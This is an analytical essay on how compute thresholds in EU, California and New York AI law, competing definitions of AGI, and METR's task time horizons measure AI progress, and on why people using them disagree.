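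Under SB 53, any developer above the compute threshold must publish a short report with each new model and notify the state of serious incidents. Developers that also pass the revenue test must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute, defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. New York copied these definitions almost word for word. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws, so both laws could still lose their force.

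### Adding dollars to the count

The first version of New York's bill combined the engineer's unit, operations, with the economist's, dollars. A frontier model had to exceed 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. The bill on the New York State Senate's site based that cost on the average published price of renting cloud computers in the United States when training began.

The combination would have made the law's coverage depend on chip rental prices. On the H100 assumptions above, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 56 million chip-hours. The law would have covered a model trained at $2 an hour, when the run costs $112 million, but not one trained at $1.50, when it costs $84 million. Two companies could have trained identical models a year apart and had different duties only because rents had fallen.

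Revenue avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the price of chips. According to SB 53's clause on updating the definitions, the revenue test is meant to pick out "well-resourced" developers. The operation count then identifies models that may be dangerous, while the revenue test identifies companies that can afford to comply. But a start-up with billions from investors and almost no sales could train a model above 10²⁶ operations without having to publish a plan for catastrophic risk. The California legislature partly acknowledged this gap in the statute's opening findings, where it warned that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and need further legislation.

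### Where the meanings pull apart

**Fine-tuning.** Companies often train a finished model further, for example with reinforcement learning, to improve it or adapt it to a task. The Commission's guidelines treat further training by the original provider as part of the same model and add its compute to the model's total. Another company that modifies the model normally becomes responsible for the modified version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

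Suppose company A trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and company B trains it further with 2 × 10²⁵. B has used 22% of the original amount, which is less than a third, so in the EU it isn't responsible for the new model. If A keeps its total secret and B can't estimate it, the guidelines replace the original amount with the legal threshold of 10²⁵. B has used far more than a third of that, so it is responsible, even though the training is the same. California counts the original run together with any further training that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On a natural reading, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is above the state's threshold of 10²⁶, so B has a frontier model.

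Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, meaning text that other models have written. If the text is private, the Commission counts all the operations used to generate it, so a developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the operations for all 100. If the text is public, the developer counts none of them, because it may be impossible to tell the text from other public text. The rule is sensible for people who have to check the figures, but a company could lower its official total by publishing its data, without changing the model.

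In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger "parent" model. The Commission leaves the parent's training out of the small model's total, even when one company made both. If the parent took 10²⁶ FLOP and the small model took 5 × 10²⁴, the small model stays below the EU threshold unless the operations for generating private training data push it over. An engineer could object that nobody would have got such a good model from 5 × 10²⁴ operations without the parent. An economist might defend the rule, since a parent resembles a machine that makes many products, and charging the machine's full cost to each product would count the same spending many times. The first version of New York's law covered models distilled from a frontier model, but the amended version dropped them.

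A model also performs operations after training, when it answers questions, and many recent models can give better answers by reasoning for longer. Astra's scores on the Standard harness varied widely with the effort setting, but its training compute was the same at every setting, so no threshold in these laws could reflect the difference. A security scholar would also want to know how many copies an attacker could run at once.

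In September 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. A developer can do this by starting from a smaller model and giving it more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's comparison is an outside estimate, and uncertainty in either total could change the result. If it's right, a compute threshold between the two totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

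### A first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly agree that the thresholds are crude. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes capability as an imperfect proxy for risk and training compute as an even more distant one. The paper still recommends compute as a starting point because developers can measure it easily, but warns against basing high-stakes decisions on it directly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) likewise lists "initial filter" among the functions of a threshold. A threshold used this way selects models for closer inspection, and the inspection determines what happens next.

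A filter has to work before anyone knows what the model can do. Developers can estimate training compute before training begins, while a capability test needs a model to test. A count of training operations also combines the model's size and the amount of training data in one number. The Commission thinks it isn't feasible to list all the capabilities that would make a model general-purpose. When California reviews its definitions, it must favour ones that developers can apply early and simply, and that outsiders can verify. A count of operations meets the first two requirements fairly well but the third less well, because outsiders need to know about the chips or the model's design to check it.

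An efficient model just below the compute threshold may be more dangerous than a wasteful one just above it, which Digital Magazin calls a structural weakness of the EU threshold. The wasteful model is the smaller problem, because its provider can rebut the presumption. The Commission can add the efficient model by its own decision or after an alert from its scientific panel. This is only a partial remedy, because someone has to notice the model first, and noticing models was the purpose of the threshold. In California, developers above the threshold are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents involving their smaller models.

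The margin of error is another weakness. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so a provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10²⁵. An error of that size is tolerable if the consequence is closer scrutiny, but much less so if the consequence is a ban.

Capability tests are a better basis than training compute for decisions about a finished model, and the EU uses them this way when a provider contests the presumption. But if a legal threshold were based on capability scores, regulators would face the dispute over which of Astra's scores to use, and a company could choose test conditions that kept its score below the threshold.

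Rising efficiency is the most serious problem, because it isn't clear which way the threshold should move. Suppose lawmakers chose 10²⁶ FLOP because models trained with that much compute might help someone build a biological weapon. If efficiency triples every year, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP can give the same help about two years later, but its developer doesn't have to report it in California or New York, so for this purpose the threshold ought to fall.

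The EU instead targets models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise over time. The number of models above any fixed compute threshold also grows as companies spend more on training. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. If recent trends continue, Epoch AI expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A law aimed at the most advanced models ought to raise its threshold, because most of those 200 won't be among them.

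Two people can therefore agree that the thresholds are out of date but want to move them in opposite directions. One uses "threshold" to mean the point above which a model could help cause a disaster, and the other uses it to mean the point above which a model is ahead of the rest. Both meanings covered the same models when only the newest ones were dangerous.

The usual response to drift is to update the definitions regularly. California's Department of Technology must review them by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. But it can only make recommendations to the legislature, and those must aim to keep the definition of a frontier model at the frontier. This would probably mean raising the compute threshold, which would exempt companies whose models are no longer at the frontier but would not address dangerous capabilities that now take less compute to develop.

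Lawmakers could write effective compute into the law to correct for efficiency. Regulators and companies would then have to agree on how much effective compute each new training method adds, and the count would no longer be easy to check. It would be simpler to set two thresholds, with a rising one for duties that concern the frontier and a fixed or falling one that triggers a short test for specific dangers. The second threshold would cover more developers every year, so the test would have to be cheap.

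### A form with some boxes missing

The Commission's rules for counting training compute resemble Star and Griesemer's standardised forms, though the comparison appears in neither the museum study nor the guidelines. Like Grinnell's instructions to collectors, the rules specify how to record something without requiring agreement about why it matters. An engineer who thinks the AI Act is pointless can produce the same total as a colleague who supports it. A company's finance department can turn the underlying chip-hours into a cost, and a regulator can compare the total with 10²⁵.

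The museum's collectors could also refuse to take part, but an AI company that wants to sell in Europe cannot. In this respect the arrangement is closer to an enforced trading zone, though the companies had some influence on the terms. The Commission held a month-long public consultation in 2025 before it raised the lower compute threshold from 10²² to 10²³. The guidelines also don't bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

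A standardised form has to record the same facts everywhere, and training compute does this only within limits. The EU guidelines define it in two ways. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the total covers only operations that directly update the parameters. To determine whether a model exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a provider counts a longer list, including the operations that generated private synthetic data. The state laws include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but their definitions have no rules for synthetic data. One model could therefore have several official totals. Training compute works much like a standardised form within the EU for one threshold at a time, but between Europe and the American states it is closer to a shared name for several different forms.

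Like the doctors' checklist for epileptic patients, the legal count leaves out information that its users might need later. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision, although an operation on shorter numbers needs less hardware. It excludes compute spent on failed experiments and on research that produced only knowledge. An economist would include both in the cost of developing the model. More efficient training methods also come from that research, so the official total omits much of the work that makes the threshold drift.

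The exclusions keep the count manageable, because a rule that assigned every past experiment to some model would be very hard to apply. But providers already have to document their methods and assumptions, so the Commission could ask them to list the excluded items without adding them to the legal total. Researchers could then test whether the parent model's compute, or the compute a model uses when it runs, predicts dangerous capabilities better than the legal total does.

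## Definitions of AGI and transformative AI

Nobody can count progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) the way a regulator counts computing operations. Some people have proposed defining AGI by training compute, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a supplement at best, because two models trained with the same compute can differ in ability. The report, written for the research organisation RAND, compares eight other definitions. Language models drafted most of its text and the researchers then checked it, so its summaries of other people's work need some care.

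### What each definition measures

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Business Standard article *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* separates two requirements in this definition. The system must handle many kinds of work, and it must do so without a person directing every step.

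"Most" can refer to the number of jobs or to their economic value. Suppose an economy has 60 clerks who earn $30,000 a year and 40 surgeons who earn $200,000. An AI system that outperforms every clerk and no surgeon can do 60% of the jobs, but those jobs account for only 18% of wages. The system is AGI under the first reading but not the second.

The charter doesn't specify a test, so people use benchmarks of office work instead. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic professional tasks. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which requires a model to automate a series of steps. These scores measure how often the model succeeded, but the charter requires a comparison with people. A score of 41.4% would meet the charter's standard on those tasks if people scored 30%, but not if they scored 90%.

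*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaced the single threshold with a scale. An "emerging" general system does about as well as an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A "competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th, and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The paper rated ChatGPT and its rivals of that year as emerging. It graded autonomy separately, so a system could perform very well but act only on instructions, whereas OpenAI's charter requires both high performance and autonomy. Forecasters can use the scale to specify which level they mean, but someone still has to choose the tasks.

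*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", so it compares a system with one person instead of a workforce. It bases its test on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up over a century by analysing how people's scores on different mental tests vary together. It takes ten broad abilities from the theory, gives each 10 points, and counts a system as AGI if it scores 100.

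| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **General knowledge** | 8 | 9 |
| **Reading and writing** | 6 | 10 |
| **Mathematics** | 4 | 10 |
| **On-the-spot reasoning** | 0 | 7 |
| **Working memory** | 2 | 4 |
| **Storing long-term memories** | 0 | 0 |
| **Retrieving long-term memories** | 4 | 4 |
| **Vision** | 0 | 4 |
| **Hearing** | 0 | 6 |
| **Speed** | 3 | 3 |
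| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Neither model earned a point for storing long-term memories, that is, for continuing to learn from recent experience. Because the total is a sum, a system that never formed a lasting memory could still score 90, so the total is a poor measure of how much work remains. The argument over Astra's harness could also recur, since people would have to decide whether notes saved by the surrounding software count as the model's memory.

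The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the AI critic Gary Marcus both co-wrote "A Definition of AGI". They may have agreed on the definition partly because it leaves so much out. Hendrycks and colleagues measure human-level rather than "economy-level" AI, exclude physical skills, and warn that a score does not directly predict automation. An economist can therefore accept the definition without accepting any forecast about jobs, and a sceptic could accept it in 2025 because the best systems fell well short of it.

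ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that could do every existing job but needed a million examples to learn a new one would meet the definition in OpenAI's charter but not this one.

The term "transformative AI" defines AI by its effect on the world. Holden Karnofsky defined it in 2016, at the funder Open Philanthropy, as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Later writers often expressed this as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, and one that grows by 30% doubles in under three. Economists could measure such an acceleration with ordinary national accounts, though only after it had happened. AI would not have to be general to cause such a change, and a general system might not cause one if its developer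 kept it to itself.

### How far the definition moves the date

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed AI researchers about two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" meant that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and "full automation of labour" meant that they could do the same for every occupation. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116.

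An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every occupation, and the forecast dates for the two should be close. Sarma and colleagues explain the 69-year gap by saying that full automation also requires firms to adopt the machines. But the survey instructions were to consider what was feasible and ignore adoption. Either respondents did not follow the instructions, or a whole job such as surgery seemed harder to automate than the tasks that make it up. In both cases, much of the gap comes from what the survey's wording made respondents think of.

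In the same survey, changing how the researchers asked about a single milestone also shifted the answers by 10 to 15 years. Sarma and colleagues themselves describe high-level machine intelligence inconsistently, in one place as beating humans at every task and in another as doing the work of most professions as well as a typical human, which is a much lower bar.

Two forecasts from 2026 use other definitions. The forecasting site Metaculus has separate questions about "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system", and only the second requires skill in robotics. By late July, roughly 1,800 people had answered the first and 1,900 the second. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May and published the results in June, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters are generalists with an excellent record on earlier questions.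 The survey's definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Who answered | What they forecast | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| **Metaculus users (July 2026)** | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| **Metaculus users (July 2026)** | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| **AI researchers (2023)** | Machines better at every task | 2047 |
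| **Superforecasters (2026)** | Better than the 90th-percentile professional, if AGI arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| **Expert panel (2026)** | The same | 2050 |
| **AI researchers (2023)** | Machines better at every occupation | 2116 |

The panel's median date of 2050 for AGI assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. The implied chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore half of 80%, or about 40%. It reaches 50% only at a later date, when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). This calculation is rough because it combines medians from two questions, but a newspaper that reported "experts expect AGI by 2050" would overstate the panel's confidence.

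A forecasting site also has to reduce AGI to criteria that someone can verify. Sarma and colleagues think this narrows the target and probably makes the forecast dates earlier than those in surveys with broader definitions. Narrower criteria don't explain why the dates have moved so much under a fixed definition. The Metaculus median went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, a far bigger change than the four-year gap between its two questions today.

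### What the wording leaves unexplained

Metaculus users expect a "first general AI system" about 18 years before the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect AGI. The two groups are made up of different people and answered different questions, one of which was conditional. Separating these causes would require asking both groups both questions. The 2023 survey tested the effect of wording by giving one profession two versions of a question. The 2026 panel asked experts and superforecasters the same question, and their forecasts were only three years apart.

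Group medians can hide large disagreements. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median probability of 60% on the question about the Millennium Prize Problems, but a quarter of them gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less. Definitions can't account for much of this spread, because the question specifies the problems and the year. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often disagree widely about when AGI will arrive.

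Other differences come from forecasting different stages of one process. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the first existence of a capable system, probably inside the company that made it, from its wide use and from its measurable effects on productivity or security. Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage and economists the last. Productivity gains came two to four decades after American factories adopted electricity, so a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right. They could still disagree about the length of the delay, because software spreads much faster than electric motors did, with ChatGPT reaching 100 million users within two months.

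### The illusion of consensus

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the term "AGI" does harm even when nobody is forecasting. People hear it so often that it seems familiar, and they assume that researchers agree about what AGI is and want to build the same thing. So they don't discuss what AI research should aim for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this the illusion of consensus. It closely resembles the counterfeit boundary object that Lasser-Chere and colleagues describe.

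They object that definitions of AGI often present a choice of values as a technical matter, but they don't object to contested words as such. Legal scholars have argued that disagreement about "privacy" is useful because it lets the concept adapt as technology changes. In the case of AGI, OpenAI's charter makes economic value the measure of success, which leaves out most social and scientific goals. They also criticise definitions that borrow from intelligence testing, because any list of abilities implies a judgement about which ones are worth having. They wrote before Hendrycks and colleagues published their ten abilities, but the criticism applies to that list too. It omits touch and movement, which someone who thought first of nursing or childcare would probably have included.

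Their evidence shows more clearly that definitions differ than that people fail to notice the differences. They cite researchers who disagree about AGI, and say that most mentions of the term in the press, research papers and marketing fall into the trap, but they support this with examples, not a count. They acknowledge that Morris and colleagues avoided the trap by discussing the disagreements openly. Exercises that RAND ran in 2024 provide better evidence that the differences have consequences. Participants planned for the arrival of AGI, and their policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

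Sarma and colleagues, who discuss forecasts and not research goals, suggest that governments could prepare for several possible AI futures without settling on a date or a definition, provided that forecasters say what they are predicting. Military planners likewise prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is, because the crisis is plausible and would be serious. Safety measures should respond to capabilities as soon as they exist, while policy on jobs can wait for signs in the labour market.

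Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should reconsider their plans if AI systems complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, or if AI largely automates more than half of AI research. Neither trigger mentions AGI, so planners could use both even if they disagree completely about its definition. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also call for several specific goals. The two groups still disagree about whether to keep the general term as a heading. The argument for keeping it is that governments are more likely to start planning for something with a name, but officials may remember the name and a date and forget the triggers.

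### A contract that depended on the word

OpenAI and Microsoft had to settle what AGI meant because their contract used the term. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the terms changed. In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft, its main investor, whose commercial rights would end once OpenAI had AGI. The only public definition was the one in OpenAI's charter, and a court would have struggled to decide when a system had outperformed humans at "most" valuable work.

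According to documents that The Information reported in December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed by 2023 to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This threshold is easier to check than the definition in OpenAI's charter, but it measures profit rather than general ability. A narrow system that designed one very profitable drug might pass, while a general system that OpenAI gave away might not. Deciding whether a system is "able to generate" that much also requires a forecast, and OpenAI would have gained from an early arrival of AGI, while Microsoft would have gained from a late one.

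In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft also gained rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including those made after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. So the companies were already using dates in place of the term "AGI". In February 2026, they confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the verification procedure still stood.

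The current terms date from 27 April 2026. In a post that never mentions AGI, OpenAI (2026) said it would share revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a limit and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence to the technology until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison concludes from the phrase about progress that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same.

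The vagueness of "AGI" may have helped OpenAI and Microsoft reach a deal in 2019. AGI seemed distant then, and each company could sign while imagining an outcome it would accept, much as climate negotiators accepted the Bali Box even though it left some countries' shares open. Once billions of dollars depended on what counted as AGI, the companies needed a shared definition. They tried a profit figure, then a panel, and finally chose dates, which don't need interpreting.

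### Whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

When OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026, four months after the clause ended, its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quoting The New Stack). He left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified but said he personally thought it did, according to Goldstuck, in *AI is now superior to humans*. OpenAI did not claim on its launch page that Astra was AGI. Days earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term".

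Under OpenAI and Microsoft's October 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to an expert panel and put some of Microsoft's rights at stake. By September 2026, Brockman could use the term "AGI" without any contractual effect. The timing is consistent with the idea that people use a word more freely when nothing is at stake, though one case can't show this.

Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived, without defining it. According to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada de*, he also pointed out that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia systems, so he had a commercial reason to celebrate. In Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), Marcus objects that announcing AGI without first defining it confuses the debate.

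People who did give reasons applied different tests. Several of them spoke to Musser for the Scientific American article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

| Who | What they look for | Is Astra AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| **Blaise Agüera y Arcas**, Google | An open-ended range of abilities, which comes with mastery of language | Yes, but so were models by 2023 |
| **Greg Brockman**, OpenAI | No fixed test | Personally thinks so |
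| **Jensen Huang**, Nvidia | None stated | Yes |
| **ARC Prize** | Learning any human skill as efficiently as a human | Does not claim so |
| **Gary Marcus** | Ten criteria that he drew up with Miles Brundage | No, it may meet one or two |
| **Joscha Bach**, an AGI researcher | Better learning from far less data | Today's systems do not qualify |

Brockman and Agüera y Arcas both say that AGI is here, but they mostly mean different things by the term. Agüera y Arcas separates generality from the level of intelligence. He regards a pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models as general but barely articulate. On that view, Astra is a better AGI than its predecessors, but its launch did not mark the arrival of AGI.

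Without the term "AGI", Agüera y Arcas and Marcus might accept all the same test results and still disagree about whether learning language gives a model abilities that extend to any other kind of task. In people, language is a distinct faculty, and patients who lose it through brain damage may still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas thinks language models have no such separation. Researchers can look for evidence on this question because it is about how the models work.

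Bach and ARC Prize both care about efficient learning, but they use "efficient" differently. ARC Prize counts the moves a player makes in an unfamiliar game, and Astra usually needed fewer than people did. Bach counts everything a system has read, and objects that current systems must first read the whole internet. A reader could accept "Astra learns more efficiently than humans" in ARC Prize's sense and reject it in Bach's, so elimination has to remove "efficient" as well.

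Marcus also uses more than one test. He co-signed Hendrycks and colleagues' list of ten abilities in October 2025, but in September 2026 he judged Astra against the ten criteria he wrote with Brundage. The two lists need not conflict, but no wider group has adopted the second. Anyone could score Astra on the first, since Hendrycks and colleagues designed their tests to be done by hand, and compare the result with GPT-5's score of 57.

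OpenAI did make one formal judgement about Astra, using a narrower term than AGI. It classified the model as its first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework. At that level, a model can find unknown weaknesses in well-defended systems and build working attacks on them, largely by itself. OpenAI then restricted the most dangerous of these abilities to a small group of vetted users. That decision did not require the company and its critics to agree about AGI.

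## Task time horizons as a shared measure

Planners who distrust the term "AGI" can describe progress in working hours instead. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, rates a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. Forecasters, investors and governments have adopted this measure, partly because everyone has some idea of what a person can do in an hour, although that varies with the person and the task.

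### How METR gets from a stopwatch to a number

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe the method, which has four steps:

1. METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark automatically. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script. An eight-hour task asks for a program that tests financial trades to run 30 times faster.
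2. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempted most of the tasks against the clock. METR took the average time of the successful attempts as the task's length. It used the geometric mean, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves.
3. Each model tried each task about eight times, and METR marked every run as a success or a failure.
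4. For each model, METR fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success at any task length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The curve then has a simple form:

**log-odds of success = β × (ln h − ln t)**

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the log-odds are zero, so the chance of success is 50%.

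On these original tasks, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Both figures are points on one curve. The odds of success fall from 4 to 1 at the shorter length to even at the longer one, which is 10.7 times as long, or about 3.4 doublings. The log-odds therefore fall by about 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4, over those 3.4 doublings, or about 0.4 per doubling. This means each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of success by about two-thirds.

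| Task length | Opus 4.5's odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| **27 minutes** | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| **2 hours 25 minutes** | 3 to 2 | 60% |
| **4 hours 49 minutes** | Even | 50% |
| **9 hours 38 minutes** | 2 to 3 | 40% |
| **40 hours** | About 2 to 7 | 22% |

A model can therefore complete some tasks longer than its horizon and fail some shorter ones. On this curve, Opus 4.5 would finish about a fifth of week-long tasks and fail a fifth of those that take a person 27 minutes. Extending the curve to shorter tasks gives a 95% success rate only at about two minutes, but Kwa and colleagues warn that they can't measure horizons confidently at such high success rates.

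A model with a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length may still succeed or fail consistently on individual tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that could tell which tasks belonged to which group would get much more use from GPT-5 than one that couldn't.

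### What each group uses the horizon for

METR uses time horizons to judge how much a model could do without supervision. In late 2025 it estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It concluded that the model posed little risk of automating AI research or of copying itself beyond human control. Even the top of the range is short, so the uncertainty probably had little effect on that conclusion. METR also warns that the horizon isn't the time an AI system can work alone, because agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

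The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, has its office one floor above METR's. Its forecasters use the horizon to estimate when an AI company will have an automated coder, a system that could take over all of its programming. The estimate depends on how fast the horizon is growing and how long it must be before a system qualifies. In the project's April 2026 update, its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, cut the horizon he requires from three years of human work to one. This removes 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by about six months if the horizon doubles every four months. METR has no year-long tasks to check the requirement against.

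The AI Futures model has also influenced work at METR. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), a METR researcher published a simplified version of the model to estimate when AI will do nearly all AI research.

Other forecasters mostly use the doubling time. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had thought very fast progress might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. When it didn't, he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than its historical rate. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from 2026, says that faster growth since then points to AGI in about three years, but that growth will probably slow again. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argues that many people took the original study to mean AGI within five years, when its results reveal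 little about AGI and even count against the most aggressive forecasts.

The UK government's AI Security Institute uses horizons to track how well AI systems carry out cyberattacks. In a May 2026 post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it estimated that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. Security scholars can use a horizon's length in hours as a suggestion of how much skilled labour an attacker could save. But an intruder usually faces people who notice and respond, and none of METR's original tasks involves another agent.

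The economics paper *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) uses task time horizons to study whether firms will build their own software instead of buying it. It extends METR's 50% and 80% trends to the dates when the horizon would reach a working day, a 40-hour week, a 167-hour month and a 2,000-hour year. It repeats the calculation 10,000 times with different samples of models to get a range of dates. The paper keeps most of METR's qualifications, and states that the dates depend on the trend continuing and can't show when customers will leave their software suppliers.

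People who share METR's chart are often less careful about interpreting it. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* describes social media posts that take it as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR itself says an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. Investors watch the chart too. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* repeats a joke that the chart is holding up the global stock market, and calls this perhaps only a slight exaggeration.

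*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) presents policymakers with an update to a safety report that 30 countries support. It reports that the longest software and research tasks AI could complete "with 50% reliability" grew from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. This includes the success rate and the kind of task, but policymakers would still need to know that few tasks in real offices are as neatly defined as METR's.

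### What critics object to

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls 50% a low bar because the main problem with generative AI has been reliability. He says AI has plenty of room to improve on the same tasks at 80% success, and more at 95%. METR can reply that the 80% horizon has grown at much the same rate, doubling every 204 days in the original study while the 50% horizon doubled every 207. This is a good answer to whether AI is improving, but it doesn't help a firm that needs reliable work today. The gap between the two horizons may also be widening. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while Opus 4.5's was almost eleven times shorter. One model is weak evidence, but it suggests that reliability may be improving more slowly than the 50% horizon.

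The 50% success threshold looks less lenient when compared with human performance. Humans succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts (about 51%) at the longer tasks, and METR ignored the failed attempts when it set each task's length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for them would raise models' horizons by 28–47%.

The range of tasks is a harder problem. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers other areas, including self-driving and operating a computer. METR found similar exponential trends but different horizons, and it expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude. An economist therefore can't use a horizon measured on programming tasks to tell how exposed accountants or nurses are. Even within software, models did worse on tasks that Kwa and colleagues scored as "messier",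 based on 16 signs such as scarce resources or a changing environment. Progress on the messy tasks showed no sign of being slower over time, but all of them were still marked automatically.

Other critics question whether human time measures difficulty at all. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praise METR's tasks but call the use of human time a flawed premise. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives a reason for doubt, which is that some puzzles about space or physics take a person moments and defeat AI systems, while other jobs would take a person extremely long and an AI system very little time. It also says that human time provides a "common currency" for very different tasks, and that the clear trend suggests it measures something real.

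METR assumes that each doubling in the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption by instead estimating the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. A model's horizon can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

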